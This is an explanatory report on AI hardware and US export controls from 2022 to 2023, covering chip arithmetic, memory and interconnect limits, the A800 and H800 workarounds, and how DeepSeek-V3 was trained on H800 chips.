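# Training links, inference chips and stolen models: how compute limits and export controls shape AI development, 2022–2026

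## What it takes to train a model and to run one

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers get it by buying or renting specialized chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China. The restrictions are based partly on the difference between what training and running a model require. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of advanced chips with very fast links between them, while running the finished model takes far fewer chips and can use much slower links.

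This difference raises the questions of what a developer can still do if it has the hardware to run a frontier model but not to train one, and whether that shortage makes stolen models more valuable. A finished model is a file that can be copied, and a developer that cannot train its own may gain more from a stolen copy than one that can.

### The chip and its limits

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for computer graphics and games. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. Most of the work in a large model is multiplying big tables of numbers, and each multiplication splits into many small, independent calculations that can run at the same time. A modern general-purpose processor has 8 to 96 cores, each designed to finish its task quickly, while a GPU has thousands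 of simpler units that all work at once (Roitman 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). NVIDIA has more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Its H100, released in 2022, has become the usual standard of comparison for other chips.

Three things limit an accelerator: how fast it does arithmetic, how large and fast its memory is, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

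A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication or one addition. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. NVIDIA lists double these speeds on its product page, but the chip can reach them only with sparsity (NVIDIA, 2024), a shortcut that requires at least two of every four neighboring numbers to be zero.

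An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and a model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and for the H100 it is 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). Reaching such speeds takes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory chips and mounting the stacks right beside the processor. The United States controls the export of HBM too. Even with HBM, an H100 could do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte, so a job that uses each number only a few times leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. The imbalance has grown. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

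### Links inside a rack and links across a cluster

Interconnect means the links that carry data between accelerators. Inside a server, or a rack whose servers work as one machine, NVIDIA's chips exchange data over short, dense wiring called NVLink. Between servers or racks, data travel over a much slower network, often InfiniBand. An H100 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. By Roitman's figures, its network link carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, each way. The total of 100 GB/s is a ninth of the NVLink bandwidth.

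Later systems still have much more bandwidth inside the rack than outside it. The ratio is again nine to one for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of the previous generation, according to figures in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s per chip inside the rack and 0.45 TB/s outside it for the successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which is now in full production. That is a little under seven to one.

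| Per chip | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity | 1,979 trillion FLOP per second | 17,500 trillion FLOP per second |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Links inside the server or rack, both directions | 900 GB/s, usually among 8 chips | 3,000 GB/s, among 72 chips |
| Links across the cluster, both directions | 100 GB/s | 450 GB/s |

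The fast links connect eight chips in a typical H100 server and 72 in a Rubin rack, a larger increase than in the speed of the links. A frontier training run still needs thousands of chips, so it must also use the slower network.

### Training

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A large language model has billions of them, and training is the computation that sets them. The weights start out random, and the training program then repeats a cycle many thousands of times. It feeds the model a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token. The program compares the predictions with the real text and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error. It then adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch.

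Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Producing the model's guess takes 2 of the 6, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error takes the other 4. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on model design, splits these 4 into 2 for passing the error back from layer to layer and 2 for computing the change to each weight. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes the 6-FLOP rule as a widely adopted heuristic and adds a separate term for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. Attention takes more computation per token as texts get longer, so the rule undercounts for very long texts.

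Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses 4. For such models, the 6-FLOP rule applies only to the active parameters, those used to process a given token. Memory must still hold all the parameters, because the next token may need different experts.

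Estimating training time with the rule also requires utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. No chip reaches its peak on a real job, because it loses time to interruptions and to waiting for data from memory or other chips.

By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, this would take a single H100 about 500 years and a cluster of 4,000 46 days. If slower links between the chips cut utilization to 20 percent, the same cluster would need 92 days, or the developer would need 8,000 chips to finish in 46. Up to a point, a developer can therefore make up for slow links with more time or more chips.

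Each of the 4,000 chips handles its own part of the job, and the chips have to combine their results before the next cycle begins so that they all continue from the same weights. Training depends heavily on interconnect because this exchange sends data across the cluster in every cycle.

### Running the finished model

Inference means running a finished model to produce output. The weights no longer change, so the backward part of the calculation is unnecessary, and inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 140 billion FLOP per token. A 1,000-token answer takes 140 trillion FLOP, which an H100 at peak speed could do in about a seventh of a second.

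In practice it takes longer, largely because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each new token of an answer. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of a server with H100s that runs a 70-billion-parameter model at 15 percent utilization and sends each user 70 tokens per second. By the 2-FLOP rule, such a server with eight chips produces about 8,500 tokens per second in total, enough for about 120 users at a time. The training run in the example above would take the same eight chips 63 years.

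Inference for all users combined takes a substantial amount of computation. Training on one token takes as much arithmetic as generating three, so a service that has generated 45 trillion tokens has done as much arithmetic as the training run. Erdil notes that the total cost of inference has in some cases overtaken the initial cost of training. But inference is easy to divide among groups of chips because requests from different users are independent. A provider with more customers can start another copy of the model on another group of chips, and the copies don't need to exchange any data.

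Fast links still matter within a copy of a model that is too big for one chip. A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2,000 GB, the memory of 25 H100s or seven Rubin chips, and needs more for working space. A desktop computer is therefore unlikely to be able to run a frontier model, but a rack or a few servers may be enough. In Erdil's model of inference, adding chips to a copy eventually makes it slower, because the added communication delays exceed the time saved.

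### Why the file is easy to copy

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model is a 140 GB file. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 19 minutes, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Someone who obtains the file needs only the hardware for inference, whereas a developer who wants to train an equivalent model from scratch has to assemble the chips and data and repeat the computation, though better methods might reduce it somewhat.

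Someone who obtains the file can run the model and, with some further training, adapt it. They still lack the means to make the next model, because the file does not include the training data, the training software or the experience of the people who built the model.

### Export controls and the measure of a chip

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government license. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. It lists which items need a license for which destinations, decides on exporters' applications, and publishes the policy it uses to review them. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), applications for China generally faced a presumption of denial, and those for most other destinations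 faced a presumption of approval. BIS changed this policy in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which the 2023 rule defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The formula therefore amounts to multiplying the datasheet speed by the bit length. BIS uses the speed without sparsity and takes the highest result if a chip handles several bit lengths. For the H100, the 8-bit speed gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 16-bit speed gives the same result because the chip does half as many operations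 per second on numbers twice as long.

The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold, and Rubin's, by the same calculation, is 140,000.

TPP measures only arithmetic performance. Two chips with the same TPP can have very different memory bandwidth and links, so one may be good for inference while the other is better for training. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the chip thresholds don't account for memory size or bandwidth, although both are particularly relevant to AI.

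China is the main case for both questions because the controls target it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its 2023 rule was meant to further restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernizing its military. It reasoned that advanced chips train AI models, which can improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems. Some requirements for other countries serve the same purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The same rule covers chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

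## October 2022: controls aimed at the links between chips

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced broad controls on sales of AI chips to China. They covered a chip only if it was powerful and could exchange data with other chips very quickly. The reasoning behind the second condition was that large AI systems need fast links between chips, while many other uses of a powerful chip do not. NVIDIA responded with versions of its best chips that had slower links but the same arithmetic speed for AI. How much the slower links hindered training depends on what data the chips exchange, how often, and over which links.

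### Four ways to divide the work

A model with 70 billion parameters is too big to train on one H100, because its 140 GB of weights alone exceed the chip's memory. The training program also stores the gradients, which are the calculated corrections to the weights. It usually keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages based on past gradients. In total, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1,120 GB. Developers therefore have to divide both the model and the training text among chips. They have four main methods, which they combine.

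In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips processes a different part of the batch with the same weights, and they average their gradients at the end of the step. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers often use a fully sharded version, in which each chip stores a small slice of the weights. Shortly before a chip computes a layer, it collects the rest of that layer from the other chips, and it deletes those parts after use. It does this once on the way forward through the model and once on the way back, and then it sends out its gradients. The amount of data sent between chips depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the amount of text in the batch.

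Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a layer across several chips. With eight chips, each holds an eighth of the layer's weights and computes a partial result for the same tokens. The chips have to add up their partial results before any of them can continue, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. They exchange activations, the intermediate values computed for each token, so the traffic grows with the number of tokens. Because the exchanges are so frequent, developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server, where the links are fast.

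Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. Data cross from one group to the next only at the end of a block. A model with a hidden size of 8,192 passes 8,192 numbers per token between layers, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so the traffic is light enough for the cluster network. But the last group has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into smaller pieces. With four groups and 16 pieces, each group is idle for three of every 19 time slots, or about 16 percent of the time.

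Expert parallelism places the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its selected experts and back, during both the forward and backward passes. At a hidden size of 8,192 and with four experts per token, this sends up to 65 kilobytes per token each way. If the experts are spread over several servers, much of this traffic goes over the cluster network. The traffic can also be uneven, because the router may select the same expert for many tokens, and the other chips then wait for the busiest one.

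| Method | What it splits | What the chips send | How often | Usual links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients, and weights if sharded | Gradients once per step, each layer's weights twice | Cluster network, partly links inside the server |
| Tensor parallelism | Calculations within a layer | Activations | About four times per layer | Inside the server |
| Pipeline parallelism | Layers, in consecutive blocks | Activations at the block boundaries | Once in each direction per boundary, for each piece of the batch | Cluster network |
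| Expert parallelism | The experts | Activations to and from the experts | Four times per mixture-of-experts layer | Inside the server, and the cluster network if experts are spread out |

*NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on 2,048 H100s that combined three of these methods to train a 340-billion-parameter model. The eight chips in each server shared each layer, eight servers formed a pipeline, and 32 pipelines processed different text.

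### What the chips send in one step

Suppose 1,024 H100s, in 128 servers of eight, train a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). The model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, and each training step processes 4 million tokens. A step takes 1.68 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, this computation takes about 4.1 seconds.

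If training uses only fully sharded data parallelism, each chip collects 140 GB of weights for the forward pass, collects them again for the backward pass, and sends 140 GB of gradients, for a total of 420 GB per step. Moving all of it through the chip's own network link at 50 GB/s would take 8.4 seconds, about twice as long as the computation.

This is a worst case, because all eight chips in a server need the same weights. The server can fetch one copy over the network, with each of its eight links carrying an eighth, and the chips can then share the pieces over NVLink. They can combine their gradients in the same way before sending them out. The network transfer then takes about 1 second. Each chip also has to move about 370 GB over NVLink, which takes 0.8 seconds at the H100's 450 GB/s each way.

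Eight-way tensor parallelism also reduces the network traffic. Each chip now works with only an eighth of the weights, so it moves 52.5 GB of weights and gradients over the network, which again takes about 1 second. In return, the chips in each server have to exchange activations. A server handles 31,250 tokens per step, and at one point in the model the activations for those tokens come to:

31,250 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 0.51 GB

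To add up eight partial results and give every chip the sum, each chip must send 2 × 7/8 of the size of one partial result, or 0.9 GB. There are four such exchanges per layer and 80 layers, so each chip sends about 287 GB per step. This takes 0.6 seconds over the H100's NVLink. At 50 GB/s, the speed of the cluster network, it would take 5.7 seconds, which is longer than the computation takes.

Adding chips shortens the computing time but not all of the communication time. If 4,096 H100s shared the same batch, they would finish computing in about 1 second. Each chip would still need about 1 second to move 52.5 GB of weights and gradients, because the amount of data depends on the model. Developers can use larger batches to give each chip more work, but beyond a certain size a larger batch adds little to what the model learns per step.

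### Overlap and stragglers

Chips can send data and compute at the same time. While a chip works on one layer, it can collect the weights of the next. With perfect overlap, a step takes only as long as the slower of the two activities, instead of the sum of both. In the example with tensor parallelism, the one second of network traffic could overlap almost entirely with the 4.1 seconds of computing. In the worst case, where every chip fetches its own weights over the network, even perfect overlap would leave the chips idle for half of each step.

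The activations in tensor parallelism are harder to overlap with computation, since the next calculation needs the result of the exchange. A program can split the tokens into two parts and compute one while it sends the other, but this usually hides only some of the delay. Overlap may also disturb the communication. Jia and colleagues compared exchanges in a real training run with the same exchanges run in isolation on the same cluster. Average bandwidth differed by only 4 to 8 percent, but bandwidth varied two to five times as much in the real run. They suspect the cause is either interference from the computation or the way the training software schedules its exchanges, but they can't tell which from their data.

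A straggler, a chip or server that runs slower than the rest, can hold up a whole run because an exchange finishes only when every participant has sent its part. Jia and colleagues ran the same training job on 16 GPUs three times, twice on a set of machines that included a known straggler. In those two runs, the average bandwidth of the main exchange was three to four times lower than in the third. In one of them, the affected groups of chips stayed at about 10 GB/s, while the run without the straggler reached about 170 GB/s within 20 seconds.

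Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on a cluster with 504 of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators or software kept a server out of a training job. Two servers in the cluster were repeatedly kept out because of slow training. Lablup also cites two studies of other clusters. Wu and colleagues found that 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs suffered from stragglers, with an average delay of about 35 percent. Lin and colleagues found stragglers in 42.5 percent of training jobs and estimated that they wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU hours. The main causes in that study were unevenly divided work and pauses in the software, while faulty hardware contributed less.

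### Measurements on thousands of chips

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of communication at this scale. It describes the training of Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. The team used up to 4,096 GPUs on Alps, a supercomputer for general scientific use. The part of Alps they used has 10,752 GH200s, each of which combines a GPU of the H100's generation with a general-purpose processor. Each server has four GH200s, so the team used four-way tensor parallelism within each server and spread the data and pipeline parallelism over the network. The main run took roughly three months and more than 6 million GPU hours.

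Early on, training speed varied a great deal between runs, largely because of slow file storage and a fault in NVIDIA's driver rather than the speed of the links. Once the engineers had dealt with these problems, communication became the main bottleneck, which they call the "communication wall". Part of the delay came from the number of messages, because every exchange has a fixed starting delay, however little data it carries. Thousands of small exchanges added up even where the links had bandwidth to spare, so the team bundled small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones. They also found that short control messages were getting stuck behind bulk data when the network was busy, and changed the network software so that these messages traveled separately.

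To measure the effect of scale, the team held the batch at 16.8 million tokens and tested from 32 up to 4,096 GPUs. With 4,096 GPUs, the system reached about 80 percent of the speed that perfect scaling would have given, even on a well-connected machine and after months of tuning. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second, which is 304 trillion FLOP per second by the 6-FLOP rule, or about 31 percent of an H100's peak.

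The B200 cluster that Lablup describes showed a similar loss with far fewer chips. Its network gives each chip 50 GB/s each way, the same as in the example above. When developers expanded the training of a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from 16 servers to 60, speed fell 22 percent, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second (presumably per GPU). They had been using fully sharded data parallelism across all the servers. To recover the speed, they switched to a hybrid version that shards the model within smaller groups of chips and keeps one copy per group, so that fewer chips have to exchange weights each time the weights are collected, which happens often.

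Jia and colleagues trained a 15-billion-parameter model on 16 to 2,048 H100s and found that the bandwidth of the main exchanges hardly changed, so adding chips does not necessarily make each exchange slower. The added communication time at larger scale came from the number and size of the exchanges. They also cite earlier studies in which distributed training commonly spent 20 to 40 percent of its time on this kind of communication.

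In the 340-billion-parameter run, about 70 percent of the recorded data went over the cluster network and 30 percent over NVLink. In the 70-billion-parameter example, most of the data stay inside the server. The proportions depend partly on how many tokens each server handles per step, because more tokens mean more activations but no more weights or gradients. In some large runs, most of the traffic may therefore use the slower cluster network rather than the links that the October 2022 threshold affected.

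### The two thresholds

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2022 required a license for a chip going to China if the chip met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, measured in effectively the same way as TPP, and BIS kept that number in 2023. The second was a total input and output rate of 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions and all the chip's connections to other chips except volatile memory, which includes HBM. A chip with very fast memory could therefore stay below the second threshold if its links to other processors were slow enough.

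BIS took both figures from the manufacturer's highest advertised values. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so a seller could not get around the rule by disabling part of the links in software for the customer to turn back on.

The chip controls took effect on October 21, and BIS reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this as a ban in practice. The rule also covered chips made abroad with US technology. Other parts of the package restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers and for factories that make advanced chips. The package was meant to make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the chips or make their own.

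In a public briefing that month, Thea D. Rozman Kendler, who was in charge of export administration at BIS, said the agency had scoped the measures narrowly to limit their effect on trade (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). Kendler described the controlled chips as ones that exceed very high performance thresholds and can also send information to other chips very rapidly. When asked what definition of AI the agency had used, Kendler replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

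According to CSIS, by targeting only chips with very fast interconnect, the White House was trying to limit the controls to chips designed for the data centers and supercomputers that "train and run large AI models". Chinese customers could still buy powerful chips for individual computers, such as game consoles. The controls were therefore aimed at inference for large models as well as training. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), another think tank, emphasized training and wrote that the rules would largely deprive China of the computing power to train AI at scale.

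Both readings fit the rule because BIS did not write a separate test for training. But a limit on links probably reduces a chip's value less for inference than for training, especially if each copy of the model needs only a few chips.

### The A800 and H800

The A100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip until the H100, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its processing figure is 4,992, just above the threshold, and its NVLink bandwidth is exactly 600 GB/s. Greg Allen of CSIS said in *DeepSeek*, his congressional testimony, that officials knew the rule would block both the A100 and the H100. They expected Chinese customers to have to use the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. Government sources told Allen that officials had also considered that a new chip might exceed one threshold but not the other, but assumed NVIDIA would need the usual several years to develop it.

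NVIDIA already designed its chips with spare parts, so that it could sell those with small manufacturing defects, and it could permanently disconnect parts of a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses. According to Allen, NVIDIA used these fuses to reduce the interconnect speed of A100s without changing their processing power. It sold the result as the A800. In November 2022 NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter and said, in a statement carried by The Express Tribune, that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. At least two large Chinese server makers were already offering it. Fortune (2023) reported that the controls had threatened to cost NVIDIA hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

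The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. NVIDIA did not publish its specifications at first, but Reuters saw a specification sheet that listed a chip-to-chip speed of 400 GB/s (Taipei Times, 2023).

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP per second | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Speed × bit length (threshold 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,800 | 15,800 |
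| NVLink bandwidth, both directions (threshold 600 GB/s for all connections) | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |

Some published sources, including CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a later review of the controls, give 300 GB/s for the H800, but the specification sheet is better evidence. 400 GB/s also fits under the threshold, even with the chip's other connections included. The H100 has another 128 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the computer, and if the H800 has the same, its total is 528 GB/s.

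The reduction affected only the links inside the server. The cluster network, at 100 GB/s per chip in both directions, was already far below the threshold, and an H800 could use the same kind of network as an H100. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the weights and gradients would take about 1 second to cross the network with either chip. But moving 287 GB of activations within the server takes 0.6 seconds on the H100 and 1.4 seconds on the H800, which has 200 GB/s each way.

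How much this lengthens a step depends on how much of the communication overlaps with computing. If the network traffic overlaps completely and the activation traffic not at all, a step takes 4.8 seconds on the H100 and 5.6 seconds on the H800, or 17 percent longer. If everything overlaps, both chips take 4.1 seconds. The H800 should therefore slow a run like this by between zero and about 17 percent, which a developer could make up for with somewhat more time or more chips. (If the true speed were 300 GB/s, the upper end would be 27 percent.) For comparison, Wu and colleagues found that stragglers delayed affected jobs by an average of about twice the 17 percent estimate.

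The slowdown is even smaller for the A800. The A100 takes about 13 seconds to compute the same step, so any time lost on the links is a smaller share of the total. Cutting NVLink from 600 to 400 GB/s adds at most half a second, or about 3 percent.

These estimates are for a dense model of one size. Slow links should affect a model with a larger hidden size less, because the computing in a layer grows with the square of the hidden size, while the activations grow only in proportion to it. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train on slow links because they do less computing per token, which leaves less time to overlap communication with computing, and because expert parallelism adds traffic.

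Developers can also divide the work differently. If the 70-billion-parameter model used eight pipeline stages instead of eight-way tensor parallelism, each chip would still hold an eighth of the weights, but only about 0.5 GB of activations would cross each boundary in each direction. That transfer would take a hundredth of a second even at 50 GB/s. However, the chips would be idle for longer and the software would be more complicated. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that later trained on H800s, adapted its methods to their limited bandwidth.

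A much lower limit on link speed would have slowed training more. At 50 GB/s each way inside the server, the example with tensor parallelism takes up to 9.9 seconds per step, twice as long as on the H100. The 600 GB/s threshold left the Chinese versions with four times that link speed. The controls also set no upper limit on arithmetic speed, so the more powerful H800 was as legal to sell as the A800. The H800 has nearly eight times the 16-bit speed of the V100, the chip officials had expected Chinese companies to use.

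Chinese buyers seem to have regarded the H800 as a clear improvement on what they had. In April 2023 the Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that systems with H800s would cut the training time of its largest AI model from 11 days to four, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023), which summarizes a Reuters report. The estimate compares the H800 with Tencent's earlier systems, so it doesn't show how much faster the same job would have run on H100s. But it suggests that the H800's faster arithmetic mattered more to Tencent than its slower links.

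The later CSIS review concluded that BIS had "overemphasized interconnect speed as a key chokepoint" and had underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The example supports this criticism of the link threshold, at least for dense models. The review is less convincing in suggesting that manufacturers could get around the limit by selling chips with "configurable" speeds, because the rule explicitly covered chips that customers could reprogram. NVIDIA complied with the rule's text by permanently changing the hardware.

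Former officials told Allen that by December 2022, about two months after the announcement, it was clear inside the government that the rule would not have the intended effect. But sales of both chips remained legal until BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023.

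## 2023–2024: training on slowed chips, and a new threshold

For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy NVIDIA's A800 and H800. *Wafer Wars*, from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the number shipped to China at hundreds of thousands. On October 17, 2023, BIS announced a rule that stopped these sales and dropped link speed as a criterion. Fourteen months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it trained a leading model on 2,048 H800s. This publicly tested the theory behind the first controls.

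### The October 2023 rule

BIS concluded that the chips NVIDIA had slowed to stay under the 2022 link limit offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" from the test. (One of its replies to public comments in the rule says that it retains the parameter, but the new thresholds contain no limit on link speed.)

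A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under the controls, whatever the speed of its links. BIS also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The area counts only silicon made with newer, three-dimensional transistors. An H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. An A100 measures 826 square millimeters and has a density of 6.0. The thresholds for data-center chips going to China were as follows.

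| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Removing the link condition was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because they have the same TPP as the A100 and H100, above the 4,800 threshold. Officials, however, said the density threshold would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily.

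The density threshold also covers smaller chips that could be designed to stay under the main threshold. If NVIDIA had split the H100's design into four smaller chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,950, below the main threshold. Their density would still have been 19.4, so the second line of the table would cover them. Each chip would have to be a tenth of an H100 to get below a TPP of 1,600. BIS said it wanted to prevent buyers from combining many small chips into something "equally powerful" as the restricted ones. This reasoning assumes that the links between the small chips would be good enough, whereas the 2022 rule had relied on slow links to limit what buyers could do.

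The advance notice requirement covered chips that BIS thought a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large systems. After receiving notice, BIS had 25 days to allow the sale or require a license. Consumer chips were exempt, although sellers of a few high-end gaming chips also had to give notice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, therefore counts whether the manufacturer designed or marketed a chip for data centers as a third criterion, alongside performance and density.

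NVIDIA told investors that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, among others, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) adds Intel's Gaudi2 to the list and interprets the rule as a signal to chip designers not to develop high-performance chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover those too. NVIDIA still designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits.

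To close routes through other countries, the rule also required a license for sales of controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and it extended the controls to more destinations. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions smuggling by smaller Chinese businesses and puts the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000.

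### DeepSeek's training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The model has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168. Each layer after the first three has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 other experts, from which the router picks eight for each token.

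The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, that required 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half as much as the 70-billion-parameter example in the first section. The run took 2.664 million GPU hours, or 54 days on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek reported no failures that forced it to go back to an earlier version of the weights. In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024.

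These figures imply that each chip performed about 343 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 35 percent of its peak at 16 bits. The Swiss team that trained Apertus got 304 trillion by the same calculation, using twice as many chips, with faster links than the H800's. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because it did most of its multiplication at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers on the lessons for hardware, gives a utilization of 39 to 44 percent, also measured against the 16-bit peak. The range depends on how one counts the computation for attention. Still, the chips were clearly not spending most of their time waiting for data.

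### How the engineers worked around the links

The main difficulty was expert parallelism. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to cross the cluster network and return in almost every layer. DeepSeek estimated that this communication would take about as long as the computation, so without countermeasures training would have taken roughly twice as long.

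DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because its constant exchange of activations is inefficient over the H800's reduced NVLink. They instead divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages. This required each chip to hold more of the model's data, so they freed memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them on the backward pass. DeepSeek describes the extra computation as minor.

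DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to hide the remaining communication. It feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, so a group of chips can work on one piece of text going forward and another going backward at the same time. It splits the work on each piece into computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts, and collecting the results. While the chips compute for one piece, they send data for the other. DeepSeek says this hid nearly all of the time spent sending data to and from the experts.

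DualPipe also reduces the time that chips spend waiting for the pipeline to fill and empty. Let F be the time for a forward piece, B the time for a backward piece, W the part of B spent on computing changes to the weights, and F&B the time for an overlapped pair. For P stages, the idle time is:

ordinary schedule: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (F&B + B − 3W)

If a forward piece takes time F, a backward piece takes 2F (half of it for the weights), and an overlapped pair takes 3F, then with 16 stages the idle time falls from 45F to 14F. In exchange, each chip must store two copies of its share of the parameters and about a sixteenth more activations. Some waiting remained, taking up 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second step in a measurement reported by Zhao and colleagues.

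Overlap also used up part of each chip. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that contain its arithmetic circuits. DeepSeek assigned 20 of them, or 15 percent, to tasks such as moving data between the cluster network and NVLink and adding up results from different experts. The circuits in those 20 units for multiplying tables of numbers went unused.

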